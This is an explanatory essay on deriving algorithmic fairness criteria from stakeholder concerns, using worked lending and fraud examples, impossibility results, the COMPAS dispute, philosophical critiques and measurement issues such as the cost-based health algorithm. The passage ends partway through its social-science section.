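# Deriving Technical Fairness Criteria from Stakeholder Concerns, with Social Science and Law

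## From a concern about fairness to a formula

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, rank or select people do so justly, and how to check this. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, judges consult them before deciding whether to hold an arrested person until trial, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Most of these systems use past records to predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan, and an official or another program then acts on the prediction. Psychometricians studied the fairness of educational tests in the 1960s, but the present literature grew rapidly from around 2016 and soon included many rival definitions of fairness. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) cites a 2018 review that covered more than 20 of them.

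Much of the difficulty lies in translating people's concerns into the fairness criterion an engineer needs, which is a requirement complete enough for a computer to check. The criterion is built around a fairness metric, a formula that compares how a system treats groups or individuals. It also specifies the groups or individuals to compare, the outcome to measure, and the tolerance, which is the largest difference allowed before the system counts as unfair. Decision subjects, the people about whom a system makes or informs decisions, seldom express their concerns in these terms. They complain or appeal to a right. The same is true of most other stakeholders. Stakeholders are all the people who build, use, pay for or oversee a system, or are affected by it.

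### What a complaint leaves open

A loan applicant might complain, "The bank turns down people like me, although we would repay." The complaint is clear, but nobody could program it as stated. Someone first has to settle who is affected, in what context the bank uses the system, which outcomes matter, and which practices the bank should adopt. No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. A survey can show which outcomes people care about, for instance, but not what the law allows.

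Who is affected depends on what the applicant means by "people like me", which may be women, immigrants, or women who are also immigrants. Discrimination law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin. These are a natural place to start, but they are not always enough. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the choices that come before any formula, describes the failed employment lawsuits that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw analysed. Black women could not prove sex discrimination, because white women did not suffer it, and could not prove race discrimination either. An auditor who checks sex and race separately can miss the same harm. The people affected also include anyone a branch discouraged from applying, who will not appear in any approval rate.

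The context includes what the bank is trying to achieve and what it can do. Researchers usually reduce lending to two actions, granting or refusing a loan. A longer loan at lower interest might address the complaint better than either, but no metric computed over grants and refusals will reveal that option.

Outcome data cannot directly test a complaint that a bank refused people who would have repaid, because the bank observes repayment only among the people it lent to. Analysts can extrapolate from approved applicants to refused ones, which is risky where the two groups differ. Or they can trust past decisions and assume that the kinds of people the bank has always refused would all have defaulted, which rejects the complaint without testing it.

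Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so formal credit histories understate how reliably they repay. More generally, the target variable chosen for a system, meaning the recorded quantity it learns to predict, may differ from what people care about. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for fairness audits, traces many harms to this step of turning a real problem into a prediction task.

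Somebody must also choose what should be equal. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) recommends moving from the general concept of fairness to a particular conception of it, such as an account of distributive justice, before choosing a metric. One can then defend the metric by pointing to the error that most harms the people affected. For this applicant, that error is being refused a loan they would have repaid. In medical diagnosis, it may be a missed illness.

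Practices cover the tolerance, what the bank must do when it exceeds the tolerance, whether a refused applicant can contest the decision, and who has the authority to decide these things. Lay people can make choices like these. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants worked through a credit-rating scenario and chose which attributes to protect, which metric to apply to each, and how much unfairness to accept. Their thresholds were mostly strict but varied from person to person, so somebody would still have had to combine them.

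A finished criterion for the complaint might require that, among applicants who would repay, the bank approve women and men at rates no more than five percentage points apart. Someone could dispute each part of this criterion without making a mathematical mistake.

### One lending system, several verdicts

Suppose that a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and that it can, unrealistically, find out who would repay. In Group A 600 people would repay, and in Group B 400 would, so the groups' base rates are 60% and 40%. In both groups, the bank's system approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It therefore approves 560 people in Group A, of whom 480 would repay and 80 would not, and 440 people in Group B, of whom 320 would repay and 120 would not.

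| Metric | What the auditor compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | The same share, and also the share approved among those who would not repay | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Demographic parity | Share approved among all applicants | 56% | 44% |
| Predictive parity | Share who would repay among those approved | 86% | 73% |

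Equal opportunity is the metric closest to the complaint. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines it, using lending as an example. People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Let D = 1 mean that a person is approved, Y = 1 that the person would repay, and G the person's group. Equal opportunity holds when P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) equals P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Equalized odds, a stricter metric from the same paper, also requires this equality for Y = 0. The bank's system satisfies both metrics. In each group, it refuses one in five of the people who would repay, so on this reading the complaint fails.

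Demographic parity compares approval rates, P(D = 1 | G), across groups without considering repayment. Here the rates differ by 12 points, a ratio of 0.79. Predictive parity compares P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G), the share of approved people who would repay, which differs by 13 points. The same decisions are therefore fair by equalized odds and unfair by the other two metrics. Mathematicians have proved that such metrics conflict except in special cases, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) concludes that most systems must therefore be unfair by at least one legitimate standard.

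Mitchell and colleagues suggest reading the disagreement as a difference in perspective. Equal opportunity and equalized odds group people by what they would actually do, which is closer to the decision subjects' view. Predictive parity groups them by the decision they received, which is closer to the lender's view, since a lender knows the prediction but not the outcome when making the decision. The lender in the example would notice that 27% of its Group B loans go bad, compared with 14% in Group A.

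Demographic parity is the easiest of these metrics to state and, on its own, the easiest to satisfy with bad decisions. If the bank closed the gap by approving 120 borrowers at random from the 560 people it refused in Group B, approval rates would be equal at 56%. But on average only 17 of the new borrowers would repay and 103 would not, and a loan that someone cannot repay may damage their credit. Hardt and colleagues make this kind of objection, and add that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. The objection assumes that the repayment records are accurate. If Group B's lower base rate comes from bad measurement, for instance because nobody recorded its informal loans, then equal approval rates may be the better guide, and equal opportunity would carry that error into lending decisions.

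The tolerance can also change whether a bank passes. Fairlearn can measure the demographic parity gap as a difference (highest rate minus lowest) or as a ratio (lowest divided by highest). With a tolerance of 10 points, the bank in the example fails, and another bank that approves 6% of Group A and 3% of Group B passes. A minimum ratio of 0.75 reverses both results. Both banks would fail the four-fifths rule, a US convention that sets the minimum ratio at 0.8, though the bank in the example would fail only narrowly.

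A gap in approval rates can also arise by chance. If each group had only 25 applicants, 14 and 11 approvals would give the same 56% and 44%, and a gap at least that wide would occur nearly half the time even if every applicant had a 50% chance of approval. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticises the standard audit, which compares one number with a fixed threshold, because it raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead proposes a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group.

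Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, use the size of a gap, its uncertainty, the number of people behind it and the cost of acting to recommend one of four responses: mitigate, collect more data, monitor, or do nothing. In their simulations, this cut the average cost of decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. However, one of their inputs is the probability that the gap exceeds an "actionable threshold", so someone must decide how large a gap matters before a statistician can estimate that probability.

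### When "positive" is bad news

Statisticians call a prediction or decision coded as 1 a "positive". In lending, a positive is an approval, which most applicants want, but in a fraud check it is an investigation, which people want to avoid. The same metric therefore means different things in the two settings.

This example reuses the loan figures, which make the fraud rates far too high but keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose 600 of 1,000 benefit claimants in Group A and 400 of 1,000 in Group B have made a false claim, and the system sends investigators to 80% of the false claimants and 20% of the honest ones in each group. Equal opportunity now means that false claimants in both groups are equally likely to be discovered. This matters little to honest claimants, who care about the false positive rate, the share of honest people whom the agency investigates, which is 20% in both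 groups.

Yet the agency wrongly investigates 80 people in Group A and 120 in Group B. Dividing these counts by everyone in the group gives the false positive share, which is 8% for Group A and 12% for Group B. A claimant in Group B is therefore right to say that people like her get more wrongful visits. The agency is also right to say that it treats honest claimants alike, because it divides by the number of honest claimants in each group.

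It is easy to lose track of whether a decision coded as 1 helps or harms the person it affects. Mitchell and colleagues code both granting a loan and detaining a defendant as 1, and their illustration of predictive parity describes applicants whom the bank denied, although the metric concerns people who receive a 1. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a safer order of work, in which the designers first state how much each decision benefits or harms the decision subjects and then derive a metric from that.

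### Comparing persons instead of groups

Group averages can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals, as they did with the random loans. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed individual fairness, under which similar people receive similar decisions, given a stated measure of similarity. If d(x, y) is the distance between applicants x and y on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of approval may differ by at most d(x, y). For example, if two applicants are at a distance of 0.05 and one has an 80% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 75% and 85%.

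The formula then depends on the measure of how far apart two people are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants who each have a year's experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. It is hard to say how far apart they are. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

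*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Testing this requires a causal model, a set of equations for what influences what, because changing her group might also change other things about her. In the paper's example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but drive as safely as anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour would overcharge that group, even without using ethnicity. A counterfactually fair insurer would estimate aggressiveness and base premiums on that.

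Counterfactual fairness requires someone to supply a causal model, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that this includes choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the definition adds little to demographic parity, a simpler metric. Silva (2024), one of the definition's inventors, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, showing how easily a system can satisfy demographic parity and still fail the counterfactual test.

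The causal approach and equal opportunity differ more deeply on whether a lender may act on the results of other people's discrimination. Hardt and colleagues hold that a perfect predictor of default can hardly be discriminatory, since it matches what happens. Kusner and colleagues would reject the same predictor if some people default because a prejudiced employer would not hire them. More accurate prediction would not resolve this disagreement.

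None of these definitions covers procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made, including what information is used and whether the affected person can contest the result. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 12 of 18 participants valued it. Even if a bank met every definition in the table, an applicant it refused without a hearing could still have a valid complaint.

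### One word, several disciplines

People who agree on all the figures may still misunderstand each other when they discuss fairness. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) surveys how different fields use the word and finds that they often mean different things by it. Philosophers relate fairness to what is morally right and to who should get what. Luck egalitarians among them hold that outcomes should follow from people's choices and not from their circumstances, so they would ask whether choices or circumstances explain Group B's lower repayment. Lawyers ask whether a decision rests on forbidden grounds, whether it does unjustified harm to a protected group, and whether it followed due process, which includes a chance to see and challenge the evidence. Social scientists study institutions and power, and many doubt that race is an attribute one can isolate in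 a column of data. Computer scientists look for a quantity to equalise in a specified task.

The main case Mulligan and colleagues discuss is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied people arrested in a Florida county and reported that, among those who were not arrested again, black people had received high-risk scores nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the vendor, answered that a given score meant the same risk of re-arrest regardless of race. In the terms used above, ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe defended something close to predictive parity. Mulligan and colleagues conclude that the two sides agreed about how the tool performed but disagreed about what fairness requires.

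They add that both sides looked only at the scores, although judges and probation officers decide what to do with them. They cite fieldwork by the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found probation officers adjusting a tool's inputs until it returned the score they thought was right. The word "algorithm" also caused confusion, because computer scientists use it for a defined procedure inside a machine, while many social scientists use it for the whole arrangement of people and software.

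The paper offers a Fairness Analytic, a list of questions under six headings, for sorting out such disputes. The right-hand column below applies the questions to the loan complaint.

| Dimension | Questions | What they bring up for the loan complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What is fairness for, and what justifies it? | Respect for each applicant, or repair of past exclusion |
| Relationship to society | Fair from whose viewpoint, and where does the system end? | The score alone, or the score plus the loan officer and the bank's policy |
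| Unfairness | What violates fairness, and who does it? | Unequal refusals, or judging a person by statistics at all |
| Protection | What should fairness provide, and to whom? | Loans according to merit or to need, or a right to be heard |
| Provision | Who must act, and by what means? | Engineers changing a cut-off, or a regulator writing a rule |
| Context | Where, how widely and when does fairness apply? | On the day of the decision, or years later when the loan falls due |

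Protection, context, unfairness and provision correspond roughly to the four questions about people, setting, outcomes and practices. Theory covers the reasons behind them. A bank and an applicant might accept the same criterion for different reasons, and then disagree as soon as circumstances change. Mulligan and colleagues also regard the formulas only as checks against particular harms, and passing such a check does not make a system fair.

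The evidence that the analytic helps is weaker than the evidence for the confusion it addresses. Four researchers built it from their reading and their experience of interdisciplinary meetings, and applied it in detail to one controversy that was already three years old. One of them hoped to use it in 16 pilot projects on pretrial risk assessment in California, but the paper doesn't test whether teams that work through the analytic's questions choose different criteria from teams that don't.

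## What mathematics and ethics can settle

The bank in the loan example satisfied equalized odds but not predictive parity. Simple algebra shows that no adjustment can satisfy both as long as the bank makes some bad loans.

### Why the metrics conflict

Take a group in which a share p of applicants would repay. The bank approves some fraction of them, the true positive rate (TPR), and some fraction of the applicants who would not repay, the false positive rate (FPR). Per applicant, that makes p × TPR good loans and (1 − p) × FPR bad ones. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved applicants who would repay, which is what predictive parity equalises. The ratio of bad loans to good ones is then also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ratios equal gives

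FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Suppose the bank wants Group A's PPV of 86% in both groups, and wants to keep approving 80% of the people who would repay. In Group A, where p is 60%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 20%. In Group B, where p is 40%, it gives about 9%. The bank could then approve only 53 of the 600 people in Group B who would not repay, down from 120. People who would not repay would be more than twice as likely to get a loan in Group A as in Group B, which breaks equalized odds. The gap in approval rates would also grow, from 12 points to 19. The bank could instead lower Group A's PPV to Group B's 73%, but it would have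 to make 180 bad loans in Group A instead of 80. It can have both equal PPV and equalized odds only if it makes no bad loans, since the false positive rate is then zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of its three conditions, calibration within groups, requires, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group turn out to be positives. The other two are balance conditions. People who turn out to be positives must have the same average score in each group, and so must people who turn out to be negatives. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

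The loan figures show why. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal that group's base rate. Let x be the average score of people who would not repay and y the average score of people who would. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Then 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 in Group A, and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4 in Group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations become one, and the bank can always satisfy it by giving everybody the same uninformative score. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system that nearly meets the three conditions must be close to one of these two exceptions. These results apply to human judges as well as software.

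A system can improve by one metric without getting worse by another, though people often take these results to rule that out. Suppose the bank finds better data and now approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups. Equalized odds still holds, and the gap in PPV shrinks from 13 points to 7, though the gap in approval rates widens to 16 points. The conflict can also be too small to matter. With base rates of 50% and 48%, and the PPV and true positive rate from before, the false positive rates would differ by about one point, which most tolerances would allow.

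The conflict also depends on the exact conditions. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a weaker version of calibration that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. The algebra gives no reason to prefer one metric over another, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

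The conflict became widely known when ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over COMPAS, Northpointe's risk tool. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both races, and it satisfied predictive parity when the cut-off for "high-risk" was 4 or above on its ten-point scale. But its error rates differed between the races at every such cut-off, including 7, which some critics considered more suitable than ProPublica's cut-off of 4.

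With those base rates, if PPV and the true positive rate were equal for both races, the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica found a ratio of nearly two, which is higher because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

The imbalance can do harm even though it was unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average extra penalty for black defendants is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the penalties ranged from one year to three and the gap were 20 percentage points, the extra penalty would average nearly five months. If high scores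 were instead used to offer support, the same gap might benefit black defendants.

The dispute may also have narrowed the research that followed. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) suggests that the dispute steered early work towards simple criteria that compare a system's outputs with recorded outcomes and use no other information.

### Starting from a moral position

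If algebra cannot settle which metric to use, a moral principle might. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two assumptions about how recorded data relate to people's true qualities. Any guarantee of fairness rests on an assumption of this kind, because nobody can observe the true qualities directly. A college might want to admit people with grit, for example, but it can only record something like a score on a questionnaire about grit. Under the first assumption, "what you see is what you get", records reflect true qualities closely. Under the second, "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same true qualities, so a large gap in their records comes from something else, such as test questions that work differently for different groups.

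Each assumption supports a different kind of criterion. If records are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly, which is individual fairness. A yes-or-no decision can still treat similar people differently, because two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them similar outcomes, as demographic parity does, avoids discriminating between them. If the groups differ in ability, the same rule would disadvantage the abler group. A college may also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy, whatever it believes about applicants' present ability, because it thinks the effects of a bad neighbourhood school should not count against them.

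*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) draws on this to argue that individual and group fairness are not really opposed, and that people disagree instead about how far discrimination has distorted the records. Someone who thinks the records are distorted can correct for this in the measure of similarity between individuals just as well as in a group metric.

It is hard to know whether the records are distorted. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, give the example of two groups whom the police arrest at different rates for the same crime. True reoffending usually can't be measured, so the arrest data cannot show whether the groups reoffend equally. The two assumptions also don't cover every case because, as Friedler and colleagues acknowledge, distorted records and real differences can occur together.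 Neither guarantee applies then.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) starts from equality of opportunity, the idea that people's prospects should depend on what they can answer for and not on circumstances such as their sex or family background. It subtracts the benefit each person deserves from the benefit they receive. Under this framework, a system is fair if people who deserve the same benefit have the same chances of receiving more or less than they deserve, whatever their group. Different definitions of the deserved and received benefits lead to different fairness metrics.

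| Metric | What a person deserves | What a person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The decision |
| Equalized odds | What her true outcome warrants | The decision |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | A prediction error, helpful or harmful |
| Predictive parity, for approvals and refusals | What the system predicts for her | Her true outcome |

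Equalized odds can be derived from the idea of equal chances. Everyone who would repay a loan deserves one, so these people can differ only in whether they get it, and giving them equal chances means equal true positive rates across groups. The same reasoning about people who would not repay gives equal false positive rates. This assumes that people are fully responsible for whether they would repay, but Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice may have shaped such outcomes. They also find a basic fault in equal accuracy, which would treat overpaying one employee the same as underpaying another.

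Predictive parity requires the luck egalitarian version of the idea, which compares people by their rank within their own group. In the paper's example, Alice has five years of education and Anna has three, while Ben has seven and Bob has five. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so they should have the same job prospects, and Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice despite having the same education. The table's other premise, that a person deserves what the system predicts, sounds strange. Heidari and colleagues defend it with drink-driving law, which holds all drunk drivers accountable for the risk they create, although only a few crash. The premise is harder to defend in lending, where an applicant may have had little influence over what makes her look risky.

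The framework is better at exposing premises than at choosing between them. Each of the popular metrics follows from some premise, so a bank that already prefers one metric could adopt the premise that leads to it. Heidari and colleagues leave it to domain experts and stakeholders to decide what people can be held responsible for, and mention the economist John Roemer's proposal that societies decide this democratically.

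### From the loan complaint to a formula

Michele Loi, who co-wrote that paper, later helped develop a method that begins with the people affected. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) ask how much each decision benefits or harms the people subject to it, which groups to compare, what gives some people a stronger claim than others, and what pattern of distribution would be just.

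Apply this to the loan applicant's complaint. Say that a loan is worth 1 to someone who would repay it and a refusal is worth 0. The groups are A and B. The words "although we would repay" suggest that repaying is what gives someone a claim, so the comparison covers only people with Y = 1. And say that justice means equality. Writing U for the benefit and E for its average, the requirement is

E(U | Y = 1, G = A) = E(U | Y = 1, G = B)

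Since U is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, each side is the approval rate among people who would repay. The condition is therefore equal opportunity, which the bank already satisfies.

Baumann and colleagues point out how much someone has to accept to get there. The loan must be worth the same to everyone, what happens to people who default must not matter, and equality must be worth having even if it leaves both groups worse off. Suppose a borrowers' association rejects all of this. It says that a default hurts a borrower as much as a good loan helps, so U is −1 for a loan that goes bad. It gives every applicant the same claim. For the pattern it chooses maximin, a principle the philosopher John Rawls defended, which favours whatever is best for the worse-off group. The bank should then choose, from the decision rules r open to it, the one that maximises

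min { E(U | G = A, r), E(U | G = B, r) }

Under the bank's present rule, Group A gets (480 − 80)/1,000 = 0.40 per applicant and Group B gets (320 − 120)/1,000 = 0.20. The earlier scheme of 120 random loans, most of which would go bad, would cut Group B's average to 0.11. The scheme satisfies demographic parity but is ruled out by maximin. The maximin result depends on the value of −1 assigned to a default. If the harm to a borrower from a default were less than about a sixth of the benefit from a good loan, the random loans would help Group B on average. Only people who know how default affects a household can estimate that harm.

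The pattern also matters. A sufficiency standard requires each group to reach a minimum and allows inequality above it. With a minimum of 0.15, the present rule would pass, even though Group A gets twice as much as Group B.

Baumann and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug whose side effects are more common in a minority group. They score a year in full health as 0, a year with untreated cancer as −0.4 and a year with the side effects as −0.8, so treatment is worthwhile only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding the side effects. A hospital that treats exactly those patients will treat a smaller share of the minority. Demographic parity would require the hospital to treat minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, withhold it from majority patients whom it would probably help, or both. Philosophers call this kind of problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

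These benefit figures are assumptions about an average member of a group. The method allows different values for different groups, but someone then has to find those values. The method may be most useful in reverse, when a company offers a metric as proof that its system is fair. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proposes this use for fairness audits, where an auditor could work back from the metric to the moral assumptions behind it. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari condense the common idea into the principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit and harm, regardless of socially salient traits that are morally arbitrary.

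### Are the metrics requirements of fairness at all?

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that most of them are not. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines that everyone is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts each person's toss from the label and ignores the room. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm seems perfectly fair.

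Now suppose that Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while Room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, half the people in each room get heads. But the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the people in Room A who get tails, and for 40% in Room B. It misses 10% of the heads in Room A and 40% in Room B. Its predictions of heads are correct 75% of the time in Room A and 60% in Room B. Even though the base rates are equal, the algorithm violates 10 of the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require any criterion that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate.

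Hedden's argument is limited in scope. It allows that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, and it mainly concerns whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group, rather than how people use the prediction. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* treats biased predictions and unjust allocations as distinct problems with different solutions. The loan complaint is about an allocation, so a bank could accept Hedden's argument about its scores and still have to justify its lending to Group B.

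Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object to Hedden's coin example in *People are not coins*, arguing that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a bank bases its forecast about an applicant on what other people did. Hedden grants that the rooms in his example are unlike race or sex, which affect people's features and have been grounds for oppression, but holds that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. This is logically correct, but a criterion might still be necessary for the predictions banks and courts actually make, and the coin example is weak evidence about those.

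Defenders of calibration say that it makes a score mean the same thing for everybody. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes this with the invented example of Emily, a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of white 20-year-old women. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but that doesn't settle what Emily's 8 means, because she belongs to all these groups. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Calibrating for more groups improves accuracy but doesn't remove the problem, and Hu argues that the same problem affects other group metrics whenever someone uses them to promise fairness to individuals. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* adds that in ordinary hiring, people do not regard a lack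 of calibration as proof of unfair bias.

Hedden's argument seems to defeat the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair in themselves. Auditors should still measure error rates, because Hedden accepts them as possible evidence of unfairness and the replies give reasons to think they matter more for people than for coins.

### Taking injustice as given

The formula at the start of this section treats the base rate p as a fixed number. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to this approach, which Green calls "formal algorithmic fairness". If one group repays less often because employers discriminate against it, an analyst who takes p as given accepts that injustice before calculating anything. Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", examines the inequalities between groups and the social structures behind the conflict between metrics. Green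 applies it to pretrial reform, where the choice of error rate comes after the question of whether courts should detain people based on predictions at all.

A bank must still decide on applications under current conditions. Reforming the labour market will take longer, and in the meantime somebody has to check the decisions. Green does not deny this, and the substantive approach keeps formal methods while adding a way to judge when they are appropriate. Hedden, who works in the formal style, similarly holds that the best response to an unfair result may be to leave the algorithm alone and instead reform criminal justice, change the tax code or use the predictions differently.

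"Escaping" overstates what reform can do about the impossibility, though. Reform could bring base rates closer together or make a bad prediction less harmful, and either would make the conflict matter less. Until base rates are equal, any imperfect predictions still in use will fail at least one metric. Green's objection is strongest against an institution that passes a fairness test and then considers its duty done.

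### What theory leaves to others

Stakeholders can weight several metrics instead of looking for a single correct one. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) describes a method that lets them assign weights to eight metrics and to accuracy, then trains a system to fit those weights. Tests on four datasets, covering income, criminal justice, credit and health care, showed how the trade-offs shift as the weights change. The method makes compromise possible, but a weighted total can conceal a serious failure on a metric to which the stronger parties gave little weight. Stakeholders must supply the weights, and the method can't determine whose should count.

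Theory helps most in deciding which outcomes matter. It can rule out combinations of metrics that no system could satisfy, and it can show what a bank would have to believe to prefer one metric to another. It helps much less in deciding who is affected, because the proofs start with groups that somebody has already defined, and Emily's case shows how much can depend on the definition. Understanding the context requires facts from outside the theory, such as whether the repayment records are accurate and what a default does to a borrower. Theorems also can't settle practices, such as what tolerance to set or whom a refused applicant can appeal to.

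## What social science adds: groups, categories and measurement

Every formula so far contains an outcome Y and a group G, but often nobody can simply look these up. Psychologists and sociologists have long studied things they cannot observe, such as intelligence and social class, and they have methods for checking whether a number measures what its name suggests.

### Constructs and the numbers that stand for them

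Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these methods to computer scientists. They use the social science term "construct" for something that people can define but cannot observe directly, such as a patient's need for care, merit, race, the risk that a defendant will reoffend, or fairness itself. To put a construct into a computer, a team has to choose observable data to stand for it and write a measurement model, which is a statement of how the two are related. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the construct and the data.

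Even height needs a measurement model. If h is a person's true height and ĥ is a measurement of it, the usual model is

ĥ = h + ε

where the error ε averages out to zero over many measurements. That is reasonable for a ruler. It is wrong for dating websites, where men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, so anyone comparing the sexes there would partly be measuring exaggeration. COMPAS has a similar problem. Its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that nobody was arrested for.

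A measure should be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives about the same result if nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model based on pupils' test results. In the UK, the Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers might have found this problem by checking whether a claimant's calculated income depended on the date the month began.

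A reliable measure can still be wrong in the same direction every time, so a team also has to check whether it is valid, meaning that it measures the right thing. Engineers usually test a system by how well it predicts new records, but this does not show whether the measure is valid if the records are a poor measure.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps choose patients for these programmes. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile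 of risk for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

Although the algorithm did not use race, black patients at the 97th percentile of its scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The cause was the target variable. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, assuming that the patients with the highest costs had the greatest needs. But care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated black patients' needs. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other obstacles to getting care, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust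 of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate the effect, they simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients among those identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different target variable. The rise to 46.5% is sometimes mistakenly attributed to choosing a better target.

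| Target variable | Black share of the highest-risk patients | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

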